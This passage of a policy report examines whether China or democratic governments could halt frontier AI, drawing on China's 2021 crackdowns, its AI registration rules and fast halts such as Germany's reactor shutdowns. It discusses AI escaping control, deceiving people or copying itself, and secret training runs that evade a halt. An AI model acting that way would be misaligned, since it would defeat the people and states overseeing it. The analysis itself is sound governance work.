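It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more cameras and would look worse in a simple comparison. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest. When the weather favoured protest, places that had already invested more in the technology had less unrest than others. Winning contracts also helped the companies, which went on to produce more new software for both commercial customers and the government, and became more likely to export.

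This is good evidence that a regime can profit from AI and that its spending on repression can also help the wider industry, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Facial recognition is a narrow technology that worked well enough before modern chatbots existed, so a government could keep its cameras and still halt the training of larger general-purpose models. The incentive to build frontier models faster depends on whether leaders expect them to do something existing tools cannot, such as reading and judging everything citizens write.

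Elected governments buy surveillance systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including a Chinese policing platform and a network of number-plate readers in the United States. Systems under both democratic and authoritarian governments shared some features that make abuse easier, such as pooling administrative data for the police and leaving gaps in the rules against misuse. The paper also points out that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Democratic governments have less need of surveillance to stay in office, but they still care about the savings.

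Economic growth gives the Party a broader reason to move fast on AI. Growth is slowing, and China's leaders have decided that AI will drive the economy over the next decade. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the New York Times that the Party doesn't want AI rules to stall growth or frighten investors away, because growth matters so much to its legitimacy.

Leaders must also consider what happens if a rival carries on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advanced AI system is worth 10 to a regime if it stays under control and −100 if it escapes, and let q be the leaders' estimate of the chance of escape. Building the system is then worth 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 10 − 110q, on average. With no rival, stopping is worth 0, so the leaders should stop if q is above about 9 per cent. If stopping means falling behind a rival, and that is worth −20, they should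 stop only if q is above about 27 per cent. The case for stopping alone weakens further if the rival's system could escape and harm both countries.

Tegmark's argument works best in the first case, without a rival, and for leaders who already think the chance of escape is high. The same arithmetic applies to elected leaders, but autocrats have more at stake because losing power can mean prison or worse rather than retirement. That gives them more reason to fear an escaped AI, but also more reason to fear a humiliating defeat by a foreign rival.

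### What China's registration rules test for

China's regulations give some indication of which dangers its government takes seriously. Since 2022, companies have had to tell officials how their recommendation algorithms work, including those behind endless video feeds, and report changes. The more influence an app seems to have on public opinion, the more closely regulators watch it. In 2023 the government extended this approach to generative AI. Services offered to the public that could sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

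In 2024, a national cybersecurity committee issued a technical standard for how companies should assess their models. Under the standard, companies put questions to a model and check its answers against a list of risks. The list starts with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the political system, and then covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The standard also advised developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but contained no test for those abilities.

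On this evidence, registration mainly tests for political content, includes some consumer protection checks, and hardly tests for loss of control. Singer similarly contrasts China's rules, which focus on information control and data protection, with a Californian law that requires companies to plan for an AI system exceeding human control. China demands more of its companies before release, but mostly to address dangers other than loss of control.

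The government also chose speed over tighter control of information when it revised the 2023 rules. Officials first proposed requiring all training data to comply with censorship and reflect socialist values. Chinese developers relied on foreign open models trained on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so the rule would have set them back by months. The final version, in July 2023, required companies to control only output that the public could see. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented the technology company Alibaba, said some influential companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

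Because of that concession, registration controls what reaches the public and leaves internal work largely alone. A laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it privately without censors checking its answers. A leadership that wanted to slow down could still use the system. Companies already expect to submit their services to officials before release, so the government could add tests for deception or self-copying without creating a new institution, though it would need other powers to stop the training.

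Regulators have been cautious about physical safety as well as political content. The Star reports that officials slowed approvals for self-driving systems after a Xiaomi car using assisted driving crashed in March 2025, killing three university students. Carmakers had expected permission that year and were already preparing for mass production. The government was therefore willing to delay an industry in which it had moved faster than any other country. But it acted after a fatal accident, whereas people who fear losing control of AI want leaders to act before an accident happens.

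### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, quickly supported him. Amodei thought that slowing AI worldwide would eventually require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

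China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded two days later. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global AI governance, and called for AI's "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). Vesti.bg and others reported this as a rejection of the slowdown. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* also called it a rejection in its headline, but noted that Guo had not directly addressed the proposals to slow down.

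According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, Guo was answering a question about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. His complaint about fear-mongering fits Amodei's claim better than the calls to slow down. He offered no slowdown, but he didn't rule one out on other terms.

Other responses were blunter. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". A commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times summarised Amodei's plan as first choking China's development to widen the gap, then offering conditional talks about slowing down. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the same newspaper that every company wanted the others to slow down while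 it kept running (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

The newspaper has an obvious political purpose, but its objection to the terms is reasonable. Amodei was asking China to limit its progress while it was behind and his own government was withholding the chips it needed to catch up. A democracy in China's position would probably have refused too. Beijing's reply is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer that left the two sides on equal terms, or of whether it would slow its own companies for its own reasons, as Tegmark expects.

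### The advisers in Hong Kong

Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November. That week, several prominent Chinese experts discussed them at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, organised by universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarised the South China Morning Post's report on the discussion.

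Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." He wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy, and did not think they should hold back progress over any single worry. But he thought governments could restrict systems able to go beyond the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

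The exception could be large, because the fear that AI will escape its limits is a main reason people want a slowdown. Much depends on how officials would recognise such a system. If they had to wait until it had changed its goals, the restriction would come too late, but acting on the mere possibility might mean restricting much of the work at the frontier.

Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University and chaired the session, warned that even the developers of the most advanced systems might not foresee when a model will break through its limits. He also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are pursuing it as well. DonanımHaber reports that Xue nevertheless preferred better monitoring of how models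 behave to a slower pace.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents and said civil aviation combines strict safety rules with continuing innovation. The comparison supports firm regulation more than it supports speed, because aviation authorities ground aircraft when they find a serious fault and manufacturers must satisfy inspectors before passengers board. If China regulated frontier models that way, it would sometimes have to halt them.

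Kanchwala's headline calls these men "Chinese leaders", but they are advisers, and none of them can order a company to stop. Even so, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that policy in China does not all come from Xi, and that intellectuals help to frame problems and shape the government's responses. Gao's exception may therefore give a future policy some respectable backing, but it isn't a commitment by the Chinese state.

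Advisers' public remarks also may not fully reflect what they think. In a system that punishes unwelcome speech, an expert who favoured a complete halt might say so only in a private memo, or not at all. The lack of open support for a slowdown at the forum is therefore weak evidence that nobody close to the leadership wants one. The warnings given there are more informative, because the speakers were under no obvious pressure to raise problems with a technology that Xi wants to advance.

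### Refusals in Washington

American leaders were no keener to slow AI. On 13 September, the day before Guo spoke, President Donald Trump played down calls for his government to do so, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He compared critics of the technology to "very negative forces" that described things that would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

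Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its advantage over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi cites Reuters for both remarks. They are plainer refusals than anything the Chinese foreign ministry said, and they come from politicians who face voters, a free press and independent courts.

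In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, and so should make that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a bigger lead would make Americans more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and getting no clear answer. She found that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up or about to win. If no lead ever feels safe, the need to get ahead first can always be used to argue against regulating the pace.

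The United States and China can therefore each use their place in the race as a reason to refuse a slowdown. The United States fears losing its lead, and China fears that a slowdown would keep it in second place. Neither fear depends on how leaders gain office, so it is hard to attribute China's attitude to authoritarianism or to conclude that an authoritarian state would be more willing to stop.

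The United States and China differ in how a refusal to slow down might be reversed. In the United States, the heads of the leading AI companies could contradict the president in public, and a later president or Congress could side with them. That might take years, and the companies could change their minds first. In China, a few leaders would have to become convinced that frontier AI threatened their hold on power, and they could then reverse the policy very quickly, without waiting for an election. But someone would first have to be willing to tell them that a technology they had promoted was slipping out of their control.

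## China's 2021 crackdowns on crypto mining, tutoring and tech platforms

Between November 2020 and July 2021, the Chinese government stopped the largest share sale ever planned, closed most of the country's Bitcoin mines and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. People often cite these cases as evidence that Beijing could halt frontier AI at will. The cases test only enforcement, because the leaders had already decided to act in each one, and they are old enough to show how well compliance has lasted.

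### Closing the Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared record and receives new bitcoins. Faster guessing improves the chance of winning, so miners fill warehouses with specialised machines and look for cheap electricity. They measure their computing power in guesses per second, called the hash rate. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a quintillion guesses per second.

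In April 2021 China had about 46 per cent of the world's crypto mining. Some local governments had used tax breaks and cheap power to attract miners. On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, vowed to clamp down on mining and trading. *China's cryptocurrency-mining crackdown spreads to Sichuan* (Shen and John, 2021) described this as part of a drive to control financial risks.

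The provinces then gave the detailed orders. Within days Inner Mongolia, which had already opened a platform where the public could report companies involved in mining, proposed tough penalties for them (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing, 27 May 2021*, 2021). In June, Qinghai, Xinjiang, Yunnan and finally Sichuan followed within two weeks (The China Project, *China’s private cryptocurrency sector effectively quashed after Sichuan mining ban*). Many miners had expected Sichuan to spare them (Caixin Global, *Sichuan to shutter crypto mining in sweeping crackdown*, 2021), because its mines ran largely on hydropower and so did less harm to the climate than the coal-fired ones further north.

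Sichuan's officials enforced the crackdown mainly through the electricity supply. Verdict's *When it rains it pours* reports that the provincial branch of State Grid, the state power company, demanded that 26 suspected mining projects close within two days. Power companies had to investigate their customers and cut off anyone they suspected of mining, while planning officials followed daily reports of electricity use. Inspections across the province had to finish by 25 June, five weeks after the cabinet committee's announcement. A former miner told the news agency AFP that working groups came to check that he had shut down and removed his machines, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). The state-run Global Times estimated that more than 90 per cent of China's mining capacity had closed.

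Some mining firms began pulling back before inspectors arrived. Fortune (2021) reported on 24 May that HashCow, which owned ten mining projects, was telling clients it would suspend new business in China and stop buying machines. The founder of another firm, BTC.TOP, predicted that Chinese mining would end up in North America. This fits the argument that a threat from a state with few legal limits is often enough to make companies comply.

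The national rules on mining came after most of the closures. On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, published a notice it had issued with ten other bodies. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the agencies classed mining as an activity "to be eliminated" and forbade power companies to supply miners. They also made preventing new mines part of how the government judges local officials' record on saving energy. Mines still winding down had to pay an electricity surcharge, which Sichuan set at 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times the ordinary commercial price.

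Miners could also no longer count on the courts to enforce their contracts. A Beijing court dismissed one company's claim for 5.3 million yuan in mining income lost when power cuts stopped its machines, holding that the contract violated public order.

### Why a reported zero may not have been zero

The best-known figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share out the rewards. A pool can see each member's internet address, and several pools give the centre totals by country. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that, on this measure, China's share of Bitcoin mining dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29 per cent in September. In January 2022 it was 21.11 per cent, second only to the United States.

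Miners can easily disguise their location: one in Sichuan who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) in Germany appears to the pool to be in Germany. The centre's map placed 3.06 per cent of world mining in Germany and 1.97 per cent in Ireland, though its researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. They also doubted that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a single month. They thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had worked through the summer behind foreign addresses, then switched to Chinese ones as they became less afraid. Miners also had a financial reason to switch, because routing through a distant VPN slows the connection and costs them some income.

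The centre's figures imply a worldwide total of about 121 EH/s in August. If all of the 30.47 EH/s that appeared in China in September had already been running there in August, China's true share that month would have been about 25 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, because some machines surely shut down and later restarted.

A great deal of mining did stop, however. Analysts can estimate the network's total computing power from the rate at which it solves puzzles, without relying on miners' reported locations. That total fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and did not return to almost its old level until late December. Single-day estimates are noisy, but this fall took six months to reverse, and disguised addresses could not have caused it.

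Miners elsewhere, including many who had left China, replaced the mining capacity lost there. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the American share of Bitcoin mining had reached 35.4 per cent by the end of August, more than double its April level. Kazakhstan had 18.1 per cent until power shortages led its government to crack down as well. The ban moved a large industry out of China within months, but world mining shrank for only about half a year.

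### What happened to the ban later

Mining never fully left China, and some of those who kept it going worked for the state. In November 2021 the NDRC announced that it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organizations that mined, according to China Daily. Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner* reports that the Party's anti-corruption agency warned the following March that some public servants were using state resources to mine. Investigators looked for unusual electricity use and for internet traffic to known mining pools. Miners responded by scattering small operations and using off-grid power.

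By late 2025 China was the third-largest Bitcoin mining country, with 14.1 per cent of the world's mining power, or about 145 EH/s, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), also from Hashrate Index, which the mining company Luxor owns, describes its estimates as a weighted blend of pool data, trade in mining machines, and the spread of the software that runs on them. Suppliers told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers had sent large batches of machines to Xinjiang.

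| Period | China's estimated share | Estimated computing power in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
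| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s | Luxor's Ian Philpot |

Although China's share of mining fell, the amount of mining there rose. In late 2025, the illegal mining that remained in China had more than three times the computing power of January 2022. That was almost as much as the entire world had in January 2021, before the ban, which was about 149 EH/s according to the Cambridge data. The two estimators use different methods, so the comparison is rough. Much of the rise must come from better machines, which make more guesses with the same electricity.

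The most recent decline is hard to attribute to police enforcement. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) mentions enforcement in Xinjiang but attributes the worldwide fall mainly to economics, as the price of Bitcoin had halved since October 2025 and owners everywhere were switching off old machines. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, China lost about 4 per cent of its computing power and the United States about 8 per cent. Over a full year, China did worse than the United States, so enforcement may have had some effect.

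Reports of raids are no more reliable. In December 2025 an industry executive claimed that mines in Xinjiang were closing one after another, and a claim that 400,000 machines were idle spread online. *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China* (Burleson, 2025) found that computing power at most large pools, including ones that mainly serve North America, had dipped and recovered within days. The lasting loss appeared to be at most a fifth of the claimed loss.

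The central government has not given up on the mining ban. On 6 February 2026, almost five years after the closures, eight authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies. According to *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*, an analysis lawyers wrote for clients (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the notice replaced the central bank's 2021 rules on trading but kept the ban on new mines and still instructed lower-level officials to find and close existing ones. It also extended the state's reach to foreign companies controlled by Chinese people or firms, because some people had used such companies to issue digital currencies from abroad. CryptoSlate (2026) also lists restrictions on the domestic sale of mining machines.

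### Outlawing tutoring for profit

On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council published the "double reduction" rules, meant to reduce homework and private tutoring. Leaders blamed tutoring for exhausting children and for making them so expensive to raise that couples had fewer. The rules covered school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education, from about age six to fifteen. Tutoring companies in those subjects had to become non-profits and could no longer raise money on the stock market. Local governments could not license new ones. The rules also banned classes at weekends and in school holidays, when most pupils had time for them.

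When a draft of the tutoring rules circulated on 23 July, before they were official, the New York shares of TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost about 70 per cent of their value in a day. Yu Minhong, the founder of its rival New Oriental, said the following January that his company had dismissed 60,000 people in 2021. By February 2022 the education ministry counted fewer than 10,000 licensed centres for in-person tutoring in school subjects, down from about 124,000.

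Those counts show that the licensed industry collapsed. They are much weaker evidence of how many hours children spent with tutors, because teachers who lost their jobs at closed centres could keep teaching in pupils' homes. By September 2021 the ministry was warning about tutors who posed as live-in housekeepers and parents who pooled money to hire a private teacher. Individual lessons cost more than a place in a large class, so wealthier families could continue more easily, which worked against the aim of making education fairer. Parents still had a reason to pay for tutoring because the competitive entrance exams for senior secondary school and university remained.

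The government first tried to tighten enforcement, with rules from October 2023 that let officials fine people who ran disguised classes up to 100,000 yuan. By then many young people could not find work and households were reluctant to spend. In August 2024 the State Council included education in a plan to encourage spending on services, and tutoring companies' shares rose because investors expected a gentler approach. New Oriental's revenue in the year to May 2024 was $4.31 billion, slightly above the $4.28 billion of its last full year before the ban, but the company had added classes outside the school curriculum and started selling farm produce on live video. Its recovery shows that a large education business can prosper again under the 2021 rules, which Beijing never repealed, but not that banned tutoring returned to its old level.

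### The platform companies

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, owner of the payment app Alipay, was about to sell shares worth about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had founded its affiliate Alibaba, publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Four regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

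Other agencies then used their own powers. The market regulator began investigating Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion dollars) in April 2021 for making merchants sell only on its site. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had suggested that it wait. Two days later the internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022 and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. None of the three companies won a reprieve in court or had a realistic way to operate underground.

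Alibaba's New York shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, and common estimates of investors' losses across Chinese technology companies exceed a trillion dollars. Regulators caused some of that loss, but Covid lockdowns, higher interest rates and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US stock exchanges also pushed prices down.

In March 2022, about sixteen months after regulators stopped Ant's share sale, the cabinet committee that had announced the mining crackdown promised to finish its "rectification" of the platforms soon and to consider how new measures would affect the market. Didi's app returned to the stores in January 2023. Ant received a final fine of about 7 billion yuan that July, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. Alibaba is now one of China's main developers of frontier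 AI.

### Why the government swung so far

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains these swings by describing Chinese regulation as a pyramid, with a few top leaders above the agencies and the agencies above companies. While the leaders want growth above all, an agency that acts against a successful company risks its own standing, so the agencies let problems build up. When the leaders show displeasure, the incentive reverses. Each agency wants to prove its loyalty and perhaps take over some of the others' jurisdiction, and courts do little to restrain them, so together the agencies go further than the leaders needed.

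The leaders learn of the damage late, often from a falling stock market, because the subordinates enforcing their wishes are slow to complain about the results. The leaders then call for calm, and the agencies compete to help.

The platform cases fit Zhang's model closely. Regulators tolerated Ant's lending business for years, stopped its share sale in days and later reconciled with the company. Tutoring is a looser fit, since the top leadership wrote the harsh rules itself, so the agencies had little to exaggerate. Mining also fits, even though the official policy never swung back, because in the model policy reverses when leaders feel an economic loss. They had described mining as a drain on electricity that contributed little, and its departure gave them no reason to change course.

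Her account implies that the central government would probably act late to slow frontier AI, after a period in which regulators had protected a favoured industry, and that its first orders might be much broader than safety required. An overly broad order can still be useful if the danger is urgent, but the unnecessary harm it causes later becomes the best argument for lifting the whole restriction.

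### Comparing these industries with frontier AI

AI developers and crypto miners both need many chips and a lot of electricity. Some sites switch from one use to the other, and Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. This overlap might suggest that a state able to shut down mines could also shut down training runs.

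A big training run is easier to find than a small mine. If China's mining machines use 20 joules for every trillion guesses, a plausible figure for recent models, the 115 EH/s that remained in 2026 would draw 2.3 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Either the authorities failed to find all of that load or local officials let some of it run. Miners can divide it among hundreds of sheds because each machine works almost independently. But a conventional frontier training run needs all its chips in constant contact, usually at one site or a few closely connected ones, and it draws so much power that the grid company has to plan for it.

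Forbidden AI training would be harder for inspectors to identify than mining. Mining machines have no other practical use, so finding one is enough to establish the offence, whereas the same AI chips can train a forbidden model and run a permitted one. A milder version of this problem arose with mining, when some operators passed off their mines as cloud-computing or data centres, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In 2022 Shanghai's economy and planning commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to search its own premises and sign a pledge that it was not mining. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Such a pledge would be a weak safeguard against a secret training run, because the operator may not know what a customer is computing and would have a strong commercial reason not to ask.

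The mining machines were also easy to move, and Beijing was content to see them go. It wanted to save electricity and keep Chinese savers out of a speculative market, and it achieved much of that even though the mining continued in Texas. A government that feared losing control of AI would gain little if its companies continued the work in Malaysia. It could stop chips and engineers from leaving the country, but would find it harder to stop a company from renting computing power abroad. The 2026 notice on virtual currencies offers a partial model because it applies to overseas companies controlled from China. To enforce such a rule, though, Chinese officials still have to find out what those companies are doing abroad.

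The closest parallel depends on what the state orders an AI company to do. Suspending a release resembles stopping Ant's share sale, because the company and date are known and a product can't be released to the public in secret. Limiting training is more like closing the mines. Restricting research could turn out like the tutoring ban, because research consists largely of skilled people talking to one another, and they keep their knowledge when their employer is closed. If so, China's record gives the most reason to expect successful enforcement of the mildest measure, suspending a release.

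The strongest reason for caution in applying these cases to AI is that Beijing could do without Bitcoin. In their September 2021 notice, the NDRC and its partners distinguished mining from blockchain, big data and cloud computing, which they wanted to grow. AI clearly belongs in the favoured group. Leaders have kept the formal bans on mining and on tutoring for profit, but they publicly retreated on tech platforms once the losses mounted. Three cases can't establish a rule, and platforms differ from mines in many other ways. But the cases suggest that an order to slow AI, on which the leadership has staked future growth, could be as fast as those of 2021 and still come under pressure within a year or two. A state may also ban an activity for private firms while doing it itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on crypto mining in May 2026, and an industry researcher cited by Philpot believes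 the state runs most of the mining that continues there.

The mining ban could succeed tolerably well even with a leak of 12 or 14 per cent, because each closed mine saved electricity whether or not others closed. But a halt on dangerous AI might fail altogether if a single developer kept going. If a secret project kept 14 per cent of the computing power needed to match the frontier on the day of the halt, and training methods kept improving at the rates Barnett cites, it could reach that level without adding a chip in about 21 months at the lowest rate and about six at the highest. A leak scattered across a hundred hidden sheds would be less dangerous than a concentrated one of the same size, because the sheds could not easily pool their machines. If the purpose were only to gain time for safety research, even a leaky slowdown could be worthwhile, because it would still delay most developers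 by months or years.

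## Fast technology halts by democratic governments

Democracies have sometimes halted technologies quickly, although people who cite China's 2021 campaigns often assume a democracy would have been much slower. Elected governments have closed reactors within a week of a nuclear accident abroad, grounded an airliner model three days after a crash, and given up a whole class of weapons after a six-month review. In other cases, they have taken decades to stop the sale of products that were poisoning people.

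### Germany's reactors in March 2011

According to OSW's *Germany’s reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent extension of German reactors' operating lives three days after the Fukushima tsunami of 11 March 2011, and the next day her government announced the temporary shutdown of seven of the country's 17 reactors.

Germany's federal government needed help from the states, which supervise nuclear plants on its behalf. It agreed with their premiers to use section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets supervisors suspend a plant's operation. The government gave this account in reply to questions from Green members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke*, 2015). State authorities issued their orders between 16 and 18 March,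 the last of them a week after the tsunami. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service and had to stay off.

The energy company RWE owned two of the reactors, at Biblis in the state of Hesse, and maintained that both met every safety requirement. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reports that RWE still shut down Biblis A at once, while Biblis B was already off for scheduled work. RWE sued on 1 April. In Germany, such a lawsuit normally suspends an official order unless the authority declares the order immediately enforceable. On 11 April the federal environment ministry advised the states to make that declaration if necessary. RWE left the plant off. A company that depends on a government's goodwill may therefore obey a legally doubtful order in a democracy too, much as some Chinese mining firms pulled back before inspectors came.

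Hesse's higher administrative court did not rule on the order until February 2013, when it found the order unlawful because the state had not properly heard RWE first and the ministry had exceeded its discretion (Power Magazine, *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*). The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeal, which left RWE free to seek damages (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). Both rulings came too late to reopen the reactors, because parliament had permanently closed all eight in the summer of 2011.

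Suing for damages was also difficult. RWE sought €235 million for the three-month halt. The regional court in Bonn rejected a €261 million claim by another operator, EnBW (Lang and Lang, *EnBW*, 2016). EnBW had questioned the halt's legality in April 2011 but said in the same statement that it would not sue (World Nuclear News, *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*). E.ON sought about €380 million and lost because it had waited until 2014 to sue (World Nuclear News, *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim*).

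The permanent closures cost the state much more. Parliament set fixed closing dates for every reactor, and in 2016 the constitutional court upheld most of the law. But it ruled that the state owed companies some compensation for electricity they had a right to produce under an earlier law and no longer could, and for investments made between December 2010, when parliament extended the reactors' lives, and the halt in March 2011. The court found a 2018 compensation law inadequate (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*). The dispute ended in 2021, when the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion to the Swedish state company Vattenfall (Clean Energy Wire, *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*).

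Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) that parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. For a high-risk technology that depends on public acceptance, the judges allowed parliament to give some weight to events that change only people's awareness of the risk. This reasoning matters for anyone who wants to act before an accident happens in their own country. The judges declined to say how much weight public fear deserves in general.

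Elections sped up the German halt, and a leader who faced no voters would have had less reason to hurry. At the time, OSW dismissed the halt as mainly a publicity trick to calm voters. The legal scholar Gerd Winter writes in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013) that the governing parties feared heavy losses in coming state elections. More than 200,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power on 26 March, according to EESI (2011), an American environmental institute. Merkel's party then lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state with four working reactors, which it had governed since 1953 (World Nuclear News, *Greens take reins in German state*).

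### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China and Indonesia grounded the model the day after the second crash, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). The European Union followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration still insisted that it saw no safety problem, according to Fortune (2019). It grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

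Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was legally easy. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) is an emergency order, which the agency's head can issue with immediate effect and without a court's permission. Aircraft in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate to operate, and a pilot could lose their licence. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

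China was therefore two days faster than the United States. The FAA said it acted when it did because new information from the wreckage and better satellite data, which arrived on 13 March, pointed to similarities between the two flights. China had acted only on the suspicion that the crashes were related. If they had turned out to have unrelated causes, the FAA's caution would look sensible.

But centralized control doesn't explain the order in which governments acted. Indonesia, a democracy, grounded the 737 MAX on the same day as China, and the European Union also acted before the United States. Boeing was a foreign company to all of these governments. In the United States it was a national champion, and its chief executive had defended the aircraft to President Trump by telephone. By the time the FAA acted, Boeing itself was recommending a temporary worldwide suspension, according to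 AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. China's quick action against an American manufacturer is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a Chinese AI company.

No government grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash, and 135 days passed between that crash and the American grounding order. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft, and the estimate justified doing so, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. Groundings were also rare. The FAA had last grounded a new type in 2013, after battery fires on the Boeing 787 (Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019)).

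The American grounding covered every 737 MAX in the country and lasted about 20 months, until November 2020. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the model again until January 2023, although the US-China trade dispute may have prolonged China's ban.

### Nixon and biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, although no accident or foreign treaty forced him to. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had recommended a review in April because he expected public criticism of the country's chemical and biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the White House ordered the studies on 28 May, received the report on 10 November and issued the decision on 25 November. The process took 181 days, only 15 of them after the report.

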